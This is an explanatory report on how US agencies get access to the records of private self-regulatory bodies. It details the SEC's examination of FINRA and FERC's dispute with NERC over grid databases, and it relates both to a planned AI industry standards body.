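# Government inspection of private self-regulatory bodies and access to their records

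## What a self-regulatory body is and how a government can reach its records

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms in its own industry. In the United States, SROs police stockbrokers, futures traders and the companies that run the electric grid. Governments accept this arrangement, and often write it into law, because the firms know their business better than officials do and pay for the policing. As a result, much of the evidence about how an industry behaves is in private files. Whether an official may read those files depends on the law that applies to the particular SRO, and these laws differ widely.

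OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for artificial intelligence. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the body as self-regulatory and modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and plan to do so without government oversight. A US agency could probably read some of the body's files, with effort and by a different legal route from the one that gives access to the files of the brokers' regulator.

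### Three kinds of body

The term "self-regulation" covers arrangements that have little in common in law. The loosest is a voluntary club of firms that agree on standards. A firm that dislikes the standards can stay out or resign, and the club acts without agency approval. It can publicly criticize or expel a member, but an expelled firm can stay in business.

Some laws reward companies for getting a private body's approval but don't require them to seek it. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law on websites that collect data from young children, an industry group can submit guidelines to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency. Websites don't have to join the group, but if the FTC approves its guidelines, a website that follows them counts as complying with the FTC's own rule.

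A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is one whose rules and conduct a government agency approves, examines and can sanction. Firms in the trade generally have to belong. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2016 it covered nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 individual brokers, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond 2016), a study of how US agencies and courts treat such bodies. Hammond calls the model "audited" self-regulation, in which the industry has power to issue binding law but works under a federal agency's oversight. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on procedure, gives a similar definition in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994):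 a delegation of power to a private organization to implement and enforce laws or agency regulations, with the agency keeping its own powers of action and review.

Some cases are borderline. Hammond leaves the American television-rating system out of the supervised group because the Federal Communications Commission approved it but does not enforce it. She also leaves out standards developers, the technical bodies whose documents agencies often copy into regulations. These bodies have no enforcement powers, and once a standard becomes law, the agency enforces it. The phrase "standards body" could therefore describe an organization with a great deal of power or almost none.

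An agency cannot easily make a private industry group a supervised SRO by endorsing it. Congress has set up nearly every supervised SRO by statute, and Hammond argues that such a statute is required in practice, though no court has directly tested the point. The nearest case she cites involves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had issued a policy statement endorsing training standards from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The statement encouraged plant operators to follow the standards but did not require them to. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Commission could not rely on the statement to meet a duty that Congress had given it.

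According to The Information, the AI body would start as a voluntary organization. It might copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but it would have no statute behind it, and the SEC gets most of its access to FINRA from statute.

### What is in the files

A private self-regulatory body that does its job accumulates much the same records as a public regulator. A government agency can use them to learn about the firms and to judge how well the body supervises them. The main classes of record are listed below.

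- Members' data, meaning the financial reports, technical measurements and other filings that firms hand over. The usual argument for SROs holds that they get such information sooner than an agency does and understand it better, which is also a reason for the agency to want a copy.
- Inspection reports, which set out what the body's staff found at a firm. An agency that has inspected the same firm can lay the two reports side by side. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, also looks at the method behind the reports: the CFTC's *Financial Surveillance Examination Program Requirements for Self-Regulatory Organizations* sets minimum standards for how an SRO examines futures brokers, and has an outside expert evaluate the examination standards that the SRO's staff use.
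- Test results. With the underlying data an agency can check a conclusion without repeating the test. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the three AI companies were considering whether their body should assess models itself. If it does, its files would hold results that no government laboratory may have.
- Minutes and committee drafts. An industry that regulates itself has reasons to shut out the people a statute protects, to squeeze weaker competitors and to settle on the lowest standard everyone can live with, as Hammond points out. A finished rule seldom betrays any of this. The record of who asked for which change might.
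- Complaints from customers, employees and rivals. These fix the date on which the body learned of a problem. A complaint from March with no inquiry until November is a finding in itself.
- Disciplinary files, including the cases the body closed without action. Uneven enforcement heads ACUS's list of the risks of self-regulation, and nobody can detect it from the published penalties alone.

One drawback of opening all these records is that firms may speak less freely to a private inspector if they don't believe the conversation will stay private. If every note goes to the agency, some firms will say less. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with what else a firm has to lose by keeping quiet.

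### Five routes to the records

The most direct route is an examination clause in a statute. In an examination, an agency's staff review a body's records and operations, and they don't need to suspect wrongdoing. The staff choose what to look at, and can trace a complaint to an inspection report and then to the minutes of the committee that discussed it. FINRA's chief executive told a conference that the SEC examines FINRA frequently and has broad authority to audit its programs and direct remedial action (Cook 2017, *Remarks*).

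A record-keeping duty is a legal duty to make and keep specified records, and usually to hand them over on request. An SEC rule, for instance, obliges securities exchanges and brokers' associations to keep the documents they make or receive in their self-regulatory work for at least five years, and to give the SEC copies when it asks. Without such a duty, a body could hold sensitive discussions by telephone or regularly clear its files, leaving examiners no record of any problems.

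A government can also make access a condition of recognition, so that a body agrees to share its records in exchange for a status it wants. Under the children's privacy rule, a group with FTC approval must keep three years of complaints about its members, disciplinary records and results of its assessments, and must show them to the FTC on request. A group that never sought approval has no such duties. Recognition can carry broader conditions too. The U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* provision forbids the SEC to register a brokers' association until the SEC determines that the association has the capacity to comply with the securities statute, which also subjects it to the SEC's record rules. How well this approach works depends on how much a body values recognition, since one that can do without it can also refuse inspection.

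Compulsory process is a subpoena or similar order for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. It needs no special relationship between the agency and the body, so an agency can use it on a voluntary club that no statute mentions. The FTC can send its version, the civil investigative demand, to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant material, whether or not it suspects that person of anything. To use compulsory process, an agency needs an investigation within its legal authority and must describe what it wants, which is hard to do well from outside the body. The recipient can object and make the agency go to court.

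The last route is voluntary agreement. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, exchange information under a memorandum of agreement. An agreement can cover material that no statute does, and the parties can sign one in weeks, while a law might take years. But they can also let it lapse, and the body has a say in every term, including how the agency may use what it reads.

An agency often has several of these routes available at once. The SEC has a statute, a record rule, control over registration and subpoena power, and it rarely has to choose among them. An agency that wants records from a voluntary association can only ask for them or issue a subpoena. The planned AI body would be in roughly the same position as a voluntary association if it opened without further legislation.

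### Power over the members, power over the body

A right of access is useful only if the records contain something worth reading, and that depends on how much power the body has over its members. A rule is binding if a member who breaks it cannot escape the penalty by leaving the body and staying in business. The statutes behind supervised SROs make rules binding by requiring everyone in the trade to be a member and letting the body admit and expel members. An expelled firm therefore has to close. The threat of expulsion also enforces lesser penalties, since a broker who refuses to pay a fine can be expelled. FINRA levied $95.1 million in fines in 2015, according to Hammond.

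Legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Caroline Novogrod rank expulsion as FINRA's most important disciplinary tool, but add that it works only where the body has market power. Members who can carry on the same business elsewhere will do so. ACUS similarly said that an SRO, alone or with others like it, must have jurisdiction over all the regulated firms.

The same power lets a self-regulatory body collect records from its members. A member that would lose its livelihood by refusing will hand over documents it would rather keep. A club can ask for the same documents, but a member that finds the request too probing can resign, and the members with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. An agency that subpoenas a club may therefore win its case and receive only what the members were comfortable sharing.

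The agency has power over the body because the body needs government approval. ACUS thought a statute should let the agency enforce the law and the SRO's rules itself, hold the SRO to its founding requirements, make it enforce its rules, review those rules and enforcement actions, and amend or repeal rules or order the SRO to do so. The SEC's powers over FINRA come close to this. Cook said the SEC can add, delete or amend FINRA's rules, suspend or revoke its registration, and remove its officers and directors.

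Statutes differ in how much control they give an agency over an SRO's rules. Even in securities law, the U.S. Code (2010) lets an SRO's fees and its interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as the SRO files them, without waiting for an SEC decision. Hammond warns that courts and scholars wrongly assume that an agency can always write the rule itself, when some statutes give it less power. In disciplinary matters, a securities SRO is subordinate to the SEC. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that FINRA's predecessor had no right to appeal when the SEC overturned its disciplinary actions.

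In the United States, the Constitution links a self-regulatory body's power over its industry to the government's power to inspect the body. The private nondelegation doctrine holds that a private body may wield government power only under the control of a government agency. An agency must therefore supervise any body whose rules Congress makes binding on a whole industry, though not a club whose rules bind nobody. To review the body's work, the agency has to be able to see it.

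Hammond's main complaint is that the agency often does not use its position. She finds that oversight agencies defer to SROs and that courts then defer to the agencies, so a private body's decision can pass two reviews without close scrutiny in either. She also notes that the major agencies could not take over their SROs' work without extraordinary increases in staff and money. If she is right, revoking a registration is a weak threat, since the agency would have to take over work it cannot do. Cook gives a more reassuring account of extensive SEC oversight, though he spoke as head of the body under examination and acknowledged that he lacked the independence of his academic audience. Both accounts can be accurate, because Cook lists the powers the SEC has and Hammond criticizes how agencies use such powers.

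### Four questions for any regime

Four questions bring out most of what separates one regime from another.

1. What law opens the records? A statute, a condition of approval, a subpoena and a contract all leave the body in a different position if it says no, ranging from a breach of federal law to an awkward meeting.
2. Which records does it open? Access to the body's own papers does not settle whether the agency may also take the data that members have lodged with it. Nor does a right to request a named document amount to a right to browse.
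3. Who else may see them? Papers in an agency's hands may pass to other agencies, to Congress or to litigants. They may also become public under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. ACUS wanted to go further and open an SRO's regulatory records to the public directly, to the extent that the Act would open them if the SRO were an agency.
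4. What can the agency do about what it finds? At the strong end it can rewrite the body's rules, punish the member that the body let off, or dismiss the people in charge. At the weak end it can write to the body and ask it to do better.

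## How the US securities regulator examines FINRA's records

American stockbrokers have regulated one another under federal law since 1939, when the industry organized the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC read nearly everything in its files. Section 19 covers what the SEC can do if it finds from those files that FINRA is doing its job badly.

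### The duty to keep records and the power to examine them

Section 17(a) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a registered securities association such as FINRA to make and keep the records the SEC prescribes by rule, and to provide copies. The SEC may require any records it considers necessary or appropriate to protect investors, serve the public interest or otherwise further the Act's purposes. The same provision covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, credit-rating agencies and brokers, so the SEC can also get a broker's records without going through FINRA.

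SEC Rule 17a-1 requires securities associations such as FINRA to keep every document they make or receive in their work, including correspondence and memoranda, for five years. The rule appears in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Recordkeeping rule for national securities exchanges, national securities associations, registered clearing agencies*, 1980). For the first two years, the association must keep the documents in an easily accessible place. Any SEC representative can request a copy without giving a reason or obtaining a subpoena, and the association must supply it promptly.

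Once FINRA has a broker's trading data, the data counts as a document that FINRA "receives," so the SEC can ask for it like any other. In some other industries, the private body and the agency have fought over this kind of data.

Section 17(b) goes further by letting SEC representatives examine "all records" of the bodies and firms in section 17(a) "at any time, or from time to time". The examinations may be "periodic, special, or other", and they must be reasonable, but the SEC decides when one is necessary or appropriate. An official can use Rule 17a-1 to request the minutes of a FINRA committee meeting they know took place, but under section 17(b) they can examine FINRA's records without knowing which committees it has.

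Congress could have limited the SEC's power to examine FINRA's records as it did for some futures bodies in the same section, but it didn't. Those bodies register with the SEC only because their members trade a product that is partly a security. The SEC can't examine their records routinely, and it must notify and consult the CFTC, their main regulator, before any special examination.

### The duty to enforce, and the sanctions

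The SEC's access to FINRA's records is more valuable because FINRA has a legal duty to act on what it learns about its members. Section 19(g), in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, requires a self-regulatory organization to comply with the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse". A FINRA office that ignores a pattern of complaints about a broker may therefore be breaking federal law, and its complaint files would be evidence of this.

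Under Section 19(h), the SEC can censure the organization, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. It can do so if the organization has broken the Act or the rules, cannot comply with them, or has failed without justification to enforce them. The SEC can also suspend or expel a member that FINRA has declined to punish, if the member broke the law willfully. It can censure or remove a FINRA officer or director for a willful violation, a willful abuse of authority or an unjustified failure to enforce.

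Revoking FINRA's registration is the least usable of these penalties because FINRA is the only general association of brokers, and more than 3,300 firms would have nowhere to register until somebody built a replacement. The SEC can discipline individual officers without this side effect. A director who expects to lose the job for ignoring a problem has a personal reason to deal with it, whatever the SEC does to FINRA as a whole.

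Under section 19(c), the SEC can amend FINRA's rules after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. By statute, the amended text counts as a FINRA rule and not an SEC rule, so FINRA may be enforcing, under its own name, rules that the SEC wrote.

### An inspection from planning to follow-up

In 2010 Congress told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The law lists ten subjects for GAO to consider, including FINRA's governance, executive pay, arbitration service and examinations of brokers. For its latest review, *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), GAO read the SEC's case files on all 21 program inspections the SEC began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. A program inspection looks at one of FINRA's operations or departments rather than its handling of a particular broker.

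One of the 21 inspections covered FINRA's cooperation with state securities regulators, its funding, its management of conflicts of interest, and the transparency of its governance. The SEC keeps its findings confidential, so the conclusions of that inspection are not public. However, GAO describes the steps in the SEC's inspections.

An inspection of this kind begins with the SEC's annual plan. The staff who oversee FINRA ask other parts of the SEC about their concerns, including the enforcement division and the division that reviews FINRA's proposed rules. They also draw on tips, complaints and regular meetings with FINRA's departments to set priorities for the year. They then write memoranda setting out the scope and plan of each inspection, and correspond with FINRA throughout. Officials told GAO that the number of reviews depends partly on resources.

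The SEC's document requests can be very specific. When inspectors from its Chicago office examined FINRA's Kansas City office in 2008, item 36 of their request was for the minutes of every district staff meeting since November 1, 2005. The Kansas City office received the request letter on July 28 and answered that item on August 7.

The inspection team meets and jointly assigns each finding a level of significance, so that no single examiner decides. The SEC introduced these levels in 2022 and trained its examiners to apply them. The SEC then sends FINRA either a deficiency letter, which lists the faults, or a letter saying that it will take no further action. FINRA replies and may commit to a correction, which the SEC tracks. For some of the more significant faults, the SEC later opens a separate inspection, called a corrective action review, to check whether FINRA has fixed the problem.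 It has conducted these reviews since fiscal year 2021.

The SEC also checks FINRA's work on individual brokers. It usually does this after its own examiners visit a firm and find something that FINRA may have missed. SEC staff can then read FINRA's examination file for the same firm to see whether FINRA's examiners failed to look, or looked and raised no objection. This is probably the SEC's most demanding test, because the SEC can compare FINRA's account of the facts with an independent one, whereas a program inspection relies much more on what FINRA has chosen to record.

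The SEC covered eight of the ten subjects on Congress's list in its 21 program inspections. It covered the other two, brokers' advertising and whether firms regulated by FINRA hire former FINRA employees, in other reviews. Transparency was the most common subject of the program inspections, with nine covering it. Twelve of the inspections covered more than one subject.

Coverage is a modest standard, since an inspector can cover a subject without learning much about it. GAO had raised a similar concern in December 2021, when it recommended that the SEC set performance measures for its oversight of FINRA and adopt procedures for tracking its findings and communicating how serious they were. The SEC fully implemented both recommendations in June 2022. The public version of the 2024 report contains no new recommendations.

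The SEC now tracks three things: how often FINRA agrees to correct a finding above a certain level of significance, how often it makes the correction on time, and how often inspections the SEC chose for their apparent risk turn up significant findings. In April 2024 the SEC applied these measures to the 19 inspections and examinations it had closed in fiscal year 2023. It met its targets for the first and third. It couldn't calculate the second because no finding that year reached the level of significance the measure uses, and officials said they expected such findings to be rare.

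That result may mean that FINRA is running its programs well, or that the inspections are missing the serious problems. The numerical targets and the definitions of the levels would help an outsider tell which, but the SEC has kept both out of the public report.

### How FINRA gets records from brokers

Much of the information the SEC can read in FINRA's records came from brokers who were required to provide it. FINRA has no subpoena power and relies mainly on Rule 8210, which allows its staff to require a firm, or a person who works in one, to answer questions, testify under oath and let FINRA inspect and copy books and records. According to FINRA's *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025), a firm that fails to respond, or responds untruthfully or incompletely, risks expulsion, and a person who does so risks a bar from working for any member firm.

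That threat is serious because membership is compulsory, and anyone proposing a FINRA for artificial intelligence would have to reproduce that feature. An agency has to go to court to enforce a subpoena. But a broker who ignores a Rule 8210 request has already broken a rule, as the SEC noted when it approved changes to Rule 8210 in 2012. FINRA can then bring a case over the refusal without having to prove whatever it was originally investigating.

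The rule covers the records that the law requires a firm to keep and other records of its operation as a broker. It also covers papers held by an outsider, such as a professional adviser, if the broker has a right to demand them. FINRA can ask for the originals. Within limits set in its by-laws, it can also pursue former brokers, so a broker can't avoid a request by resigning the day it arrives.

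FINRA also does not accept foreign law as a reason to withhold information. Its members have registered staff in about 75 countries, some of which restrict what people may tell an overseas regulator. FINRA cites a Chinese securities law, a French blocking statute and the Swiss criminal code as examples. It says that Rule 8210 contains no exception for such laws, and that a firm with foreign operations must arrange its affairs so that it can comply. A broker in one of those countries might have to choose between breaking local law and losing a career in American securities. If FINRA sees a possible conflict when a firm applies for membership, the firm must give assurances that it can comply.

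FINRA changed the rule again in 2026, and though the change was small, it shows how closely the SEC supervises FINRA's rulebook. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), FINRA has sent its requests to firms only through its online portal since May 26. Before that, it also had to mail a paper copy. FINRA filed the change as "non-controversial", which let it take effect without SEC approval, but the SEC still published it for comment and had 60 days to suspend it.

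The SEC can use its access to FINRA's records to obtain what FINRA collects from brokers. FINRA obtains a document under Rule 8210 by threatening a broker's livelihood, and the document then falls under Rule 17a-1, so the SEC can get a copy on request. The SEC can also examine a brokerage firm's records directly under section 17(b), but that section doesn't oblige an individual broker to answer questions. The SEC would normally need a subpoena to compel testimony, whereas FINRA can take it under its own rule. The SEC can then read the transcript in FINRA's files.

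### When a FINRA demand becomes a government demand

This arrangement raises a constitutional concern. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, but it restrains only the government, not private bodies. A broker can invoke it when SEC lawyers question him, but if he refuses to answer FINRA's questions on the same ground, FINRA can bar him from the industry.

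Courts have mostly accepted this, reasoning that FINRA acts for itself. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), brokers who faced Rule 8210 interviews during a criminal investigation argued that the NASD was working for the prosecutors. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument because the demands had come from the NASD's own investigation.

On that reasoning, whether a FINRA demand counts as government action depends on who is behind it. The SEC can approve Rule 8210, inspect how FINRA uses it and read the testimony afterwards without turning FINRA's questions into government action. That conclusion would be much less secure if SEC lawyers had picked the witness, written the questions or asked FINRA to take the testimony because they expected the witness to refuse to answer the SEC. A court might then treat the demand as the government's. In that case, the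 witness could claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and FINRA could not bar him for claiming it.

So the SEC has to be a little careful with a body that it otherwise controls very closely. It can order FINRA to improve its investigations in general, and the Act obliges FINRA to investigate. The more the SEC directs a specific inquiry, though, the more it risks losing the advantage of having a private body conduct it. (Brokers have also attacked FINRA's whole structure as an unlawful handover of government power, an argument that has gone furthest in horse racing.)

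### The 1996 report on the NASD

The SEC's worst experience with self-regulation in the stock market came from a problem that its oversight had not stopped. In the early 1990s, the NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Trading on Nasdaq went through market makers, firms that quote one price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to ordinary investors.

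In 1994, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the gap between market makers' buying and selling prices could be as small as 12.5 cents. That spring, a widely publicized study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz suggested that market makers were avoiding odd eighths in many stocks. If every firm quotes prices such as $20¼ and $20½ but never odd eighths such as $20⅜, the gap cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, rather than as little as $125.

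The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. It took testimony from traders and from NASD officers, employees and committee members, and examined more than twenty market-making firms. The NASD produced over a year of quotation and trading data for the entire market. The SEC also subpoenaed tapes of dealers' telephone lines, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings. It used its examination power to obtain what the regulated bodies had on file and its subpoena power to obtain the rest.

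On August 8 the SEC (1996) announced its conclusions and a settlement. It found, in a report since posted on its website (SEC 2023), that market makers had widely followed the even-eighths convention and had sometimes harassed firms that broke it. They had also shared information about customers' orders and repeatedly failed to honor their quoted prices. Like the Justice Department before it, the SEC found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers, but it considered the convention harmful with or without one.

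The SEC's findings about the NASD were harsher. By 1990 the NASD had known of facts that pointed to the convention, but for years it had failed to conduct an appropriate inquiry. It had also been lax in enforcing its rules on honoring quotes and reporting trades. The SEC attributed much of this to the market makers' influence inside the organization. The committee that shaped Nasdaq's trading rules consisted largely of dealers. In each region, one committee of members decided whom to charge, judged the cases and voted on membership applications.

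The SEC found that the NASD had violated section 19(g) and censured it under section 19(h). The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It gave its board a non-industry majority, separated its regulatory arm from the market it owned, and committed $100 million over about five years to surveillance, examination and enforcement.

For about four years before the SEC opened its formal inquiry, the NASD had facts that pointed to the problem, and the SEC had a legal right to examine the NASD's records. The SEC opened the inquiry only after an academic study, private lawsuits and newspaper stories. A right to examine records is of limited use to an agency that doesn't know what to look for, and the people who did know were the members who benefited. In its report, the SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market and preventing such conduct.

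### The altered minutes

During the SEC's 2008 inspection of FINRA's Kansas City office, the office's director had the minutes of three staff meetings changed hours before the office sent them to the SEC on a CD. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), someone deleted or edited parts of the minutes, including whole passages, and replaced the original author's signature with the director's. The order doesn't explain what the director wanted to hide.

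The Kansas City incident was the third of its kind in eight years. In 2004 an NASD director misled SEC examiners with misdated or otherwise altered documents. In 2005 an SEC inspection team received misleading documents that were supposedly for internal use only. The organization took corrective steps each time, and after 2006 it improved its training and procedures for handling documents, but these measures did not stop the Kansas City director.

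In June 2010, nearly two years later, an anonymous whistleblower reported the changes through FINRA's internal complaint system. The SEC's inspectors had not discovered them. FINRA's auditors began investigating within days of the report. The director resigned on September 20, and FINRA wrote to the SEC the same day.

The SEC found that FINRA had broken section 17(a) and Rule 17a-1. Neither provision mentions honesty, but the SEC reasoned that a duty to keep and furnish records includes a duty to keep and furnish complete and accurate ones, since an examination would otherwise be of little use. FINRA neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to provide more training, including a podcast for all staff, and to brief each unit before that unit produced documents for an on-site examination. It also had to hire an independent consultant, whose recommendations would bind FINRA if the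 two couldn't agree on an alternative.

The SEC did not fine FINRA. InvestmentNews, in *Finra director doctored records before inspection*, reported that under FINRA's own guidelines a broker who falsified documents could face a fine, a suspension or a bar, depending on the severity of the violation. The contrast is awkward for FINRA, but the guidelines apply to the people and firms it disciplines, and the director had already lost his job. A fine on FINRA would have come out of money that it raises largely from brokers, most of whom knew nothing about the Kansas City minutes. The case for a heavier penalty is that two earlier rounds of corrective action had failed. The SEC responded with a third, more elaborate round.

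The case also shows how much an examination depends on the body's cooperation, even with a statute behind it. The inspectors had the legal right to see the originals, but they asked for copies and received altered ones that gave them no reason for suspicion. The SEC found out because an employee knew about the changes and had a channel for reporting them. A government that wants a right of inspection should probably consider whistleblowers at the same time.

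### Who else can see the SEC's findings

Congress gave the SEC access to FINRA's files but has made it very hard for the public to see what the SEC examines. FINRA runs nearly all securities arbitration in the United States, and the SEC inspects how it does so. The leading case began when the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, a group of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with their brokers, requested the SEC's records of those inspections under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC found 65 boxes of possibly relevant material, much of it about complaints from people who had been through arbitration, and refused to release any of it.

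The SEC relied on Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects material "contained in or related to" examination reports by an agency that supervises financial institutions. A federal trial judge upheld the SEC's refusal to release the records in 2013, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed in *Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2014).

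PIABA argued from the purpose of the exemption, which Congress wrote to protect banks because a leaked report on a bank's finances could start a panic. PIABA said that "examination report" was a technical term that came from this history and covered only financial information. The records in the 65 boxes were about how FINRA recruited arbitrators, chose them for cases and checked their disclosures, so releasing them would not cause that kind of panic.

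The SEC answered that the word "examination" has an ordinary meaning and that nothing in the statute limits it to finances. It also argued that its examiners depend on cooperation from the bodies they inspect, and that those bodies will cooperate less if the results may be disclosed.

The court found for the SEC largely because Congress changed the law in 2010. Any entity that the SEC regulates, supervises or examines under the Exchange Act now counts as a financial institution for the purposes of the Freedom of Information Act. The judges used the National Football League as an example. If Congress put the SEC in charge of football, they reasoned, an SEC report on players' concussions would be an examination report on a financial institution, and the SEC could keep it secret. They applied the same reading to the arbitration files, including those that began with a customer's complaint. Their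 ruling covers only the SEC because the 2010 definition applies only to that agency.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the law required this result but strongly disliked it. She accepted that cooperation between an agency and the firms it supervises has some value, but thought this alone shouldn't override the general rule in favor of disclosure. She thought repeated regulatory failures and bailouts had given the public good reason to doubt how well anyone was overseeing the financial system. She called the 2010 amendment "ill-conceived" and asked Congress to reconsider it.

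The argument that secrecy encourages cooperation is weaker for FINRA than for most bodies. An agency that relies on voluntary disclosure loses its information if it breaks a confidence. FINRA, however, has to hand over its documents by law, and secrecy did not keep the Kansas City minutes accurate. Still, much of the SEC's oversight consists of conversation, such as the regular meetings at which FINRA's managers discuss current problems, and no rule can force a manager to volunteer a doubt. Some secrecy also helps enforcement, because a dishonest broker could use a published list of weaknesses in FINRA's surveillance. Neither reason applies strongly to how FINRA picks arbitrators, or to a problem that it corrected years ago. A rule that released reports after a delay, with the surveillance details removed, would meet most objections on both sides.

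For now, GAO's review is the closest thing to an outside check. Its auditors can read the SEC's case files, and they sent a full report to Congress in July 2024. They then spent about four months working with the SEC on a public version, which omits the chapter on what the SEC's inspectors had found at FINRA and an appendix on the scope and findings of one 2023 inspection.

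## The electricity regulator's dispute over access to the grid body's databases

The SEC can read brokers' data in FINRA's files by asking for it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises the American electric grid, had to write a new rule in 2016 before it could do the same with power companies' data. The data belonged to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that writes and enforces standards for keeping the grid running. NERC and most other commenters opposed the rule, partly because they feared that companies would tell NERC less if FERC could also read the information.

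### How a grid standard becomes binding

NERC's standards were once voluntary. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC certify one organization to set mandatory standards for the country except Alaska and Hawaii. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it in July 2006. Under a note to section 215 in the U.S. Code, the organization is not part of the U.S. government.

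NERC drafts each standard and files it with FERC, which may approve the standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on technical content, but it may not defer to NERC about a standard's effect on competition. If FERC disapproves of a draft, it sends the draft back to NERC. It can't rewrite the text itself, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules.

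FERC can, however, order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject. It did so for geomagnetic disturbances in 2013 and for physical attacks on the grid in 2014. In September 2025, it ordered NERC to write new or modified standards on how power companies manage risks from their suppliers (Order No. 912, *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions*, 2025).

Once FERC approves a standard, it binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, which consists of the high-voltage network and the power plants needed to keep it stable. A company can't avoid this duty by resigning from NERC, because the duty comes with running the equipment.

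NERC can fine a company for a breach after giving it notice and the opportunity for a hearing. It must send FERC the record of the case, and the fine can't take effect until the 31st day after it does so. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, and can punish companies on its own initiative. This procedure doesn't give FERC information about problems that never led to a penalty.

Section 215 has no equivalent of the SEC's power to examine "all records". FERC instead relied on a regulation it adopted in 2006, section 39.2(d), which obliges NERC to provide "such information as is necessary to implement section 215". That wording leaves room for disagreement about what is necessary, and FERC and NERC disagreed about it in 2015.

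### What FERC wanted to see

In 2014 FERC's staff asked NERC for outage data to help calculate one of FERC's performance measures, and NERC offered aggregated figures. On September 17, 2015, FERC proposed to give itself standing access to the underlying records in three databases. FERC's *Availability of Certain North American Electric Reliability Corporation Databases to the Commission* (2016), usually called Order No. 824, describes what the databases hold.

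- The transmission database covers outages on high-voltage lines and transformers. Since January 2008 owners have had to report when each outage began, how long it lasted and what caused it, using codes for causes such as lightning, vandalism and failed equipment. They reported 10,787 events from 2012 to 2014.
- The generator database covers more than 5,000 generating units. Reporting became mandatory in 2012 for conventional units with a capacity of 50 megawatts or more, and in 2013 for those of 20 megawatts or more. Owners must report each unit's design, its monthly performance, and when and how far it was unable to generate. The cause codes include personnel errors.
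- The third database covers misoperations of protection systems, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment before the damage spreads. A protection system misoperates if it fails to do this, or if it disconnects equipment that was working properly. Companies reported about 2,000 misoperations in 2014. Misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse, including the one that hit the Northeast in August 2003.

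NERC published yearly figures for each region and kept the individual records confidential. FERC had generally worked from such summaries since 2005, but it concluded that they did not let it do the analysis it needed. For example, if one make of relay failed at several neighboring substations on the same afternoon, the region's yearly total would include those misoperations without showing that they had a common cause.

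NERC offered anonymized records as a compromise. It would supply a first set within 90 days, and a working group of NERC and FERC staff would then design tools for searching the rest. NERC already had such a tool for the generator data. FERC's chairman, Norman Bay, had given the idea some support at a conference in June 2015, when he asked whether masking companies' identities might ease concerns about confidentiality.

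FERC rejected the compromise because removing companies' names would not make the records anonymous. An engineer can often identify a power plant from its location and characteristics, so NERC would have to mask those as well. FERC expected to lose the names and locations of facilities, the descriptions of events, the list of equipment that a misoperation had disconnected, and the corrective actions. Without these details, it could not trace a cascading failure from one outage to the next or match NERC's records with disturbance reports from other sources.

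### The objections

FERC received 13 sets of comments on its proposal, and only four commenters supported it or did not oppose it. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2015) argued that the detailed records could help someone find weak points in the grid. Once FERC downloaded them, they could become government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemptions would probably cover them, but an exemption permits an agency to withhold a record without requiring it to. In 2007 FERC had released protected grid information, under nondisclosure agreements, to several people it decided had a legitimate need for it. The utilities' trade associations added that FERC's staff might lose a laptop or send an email to the wrong person.

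NERC's argument about candor concerned data that companies gave it voluntarily, such as some records on small generators and renewable power that no rule required at the time. NERC warned that companies might go back to answering only mandatory requests, which would leave both NERC and FERC knowing less about the grid. (The nuclear industry makes a similar argument about its private inspections.) NERC had evidence that voluntary data was useful, because its review of voluntary reports on wind power had led it to make reporting mandatory for wind farms of 75 megawatts or more from January 2017.

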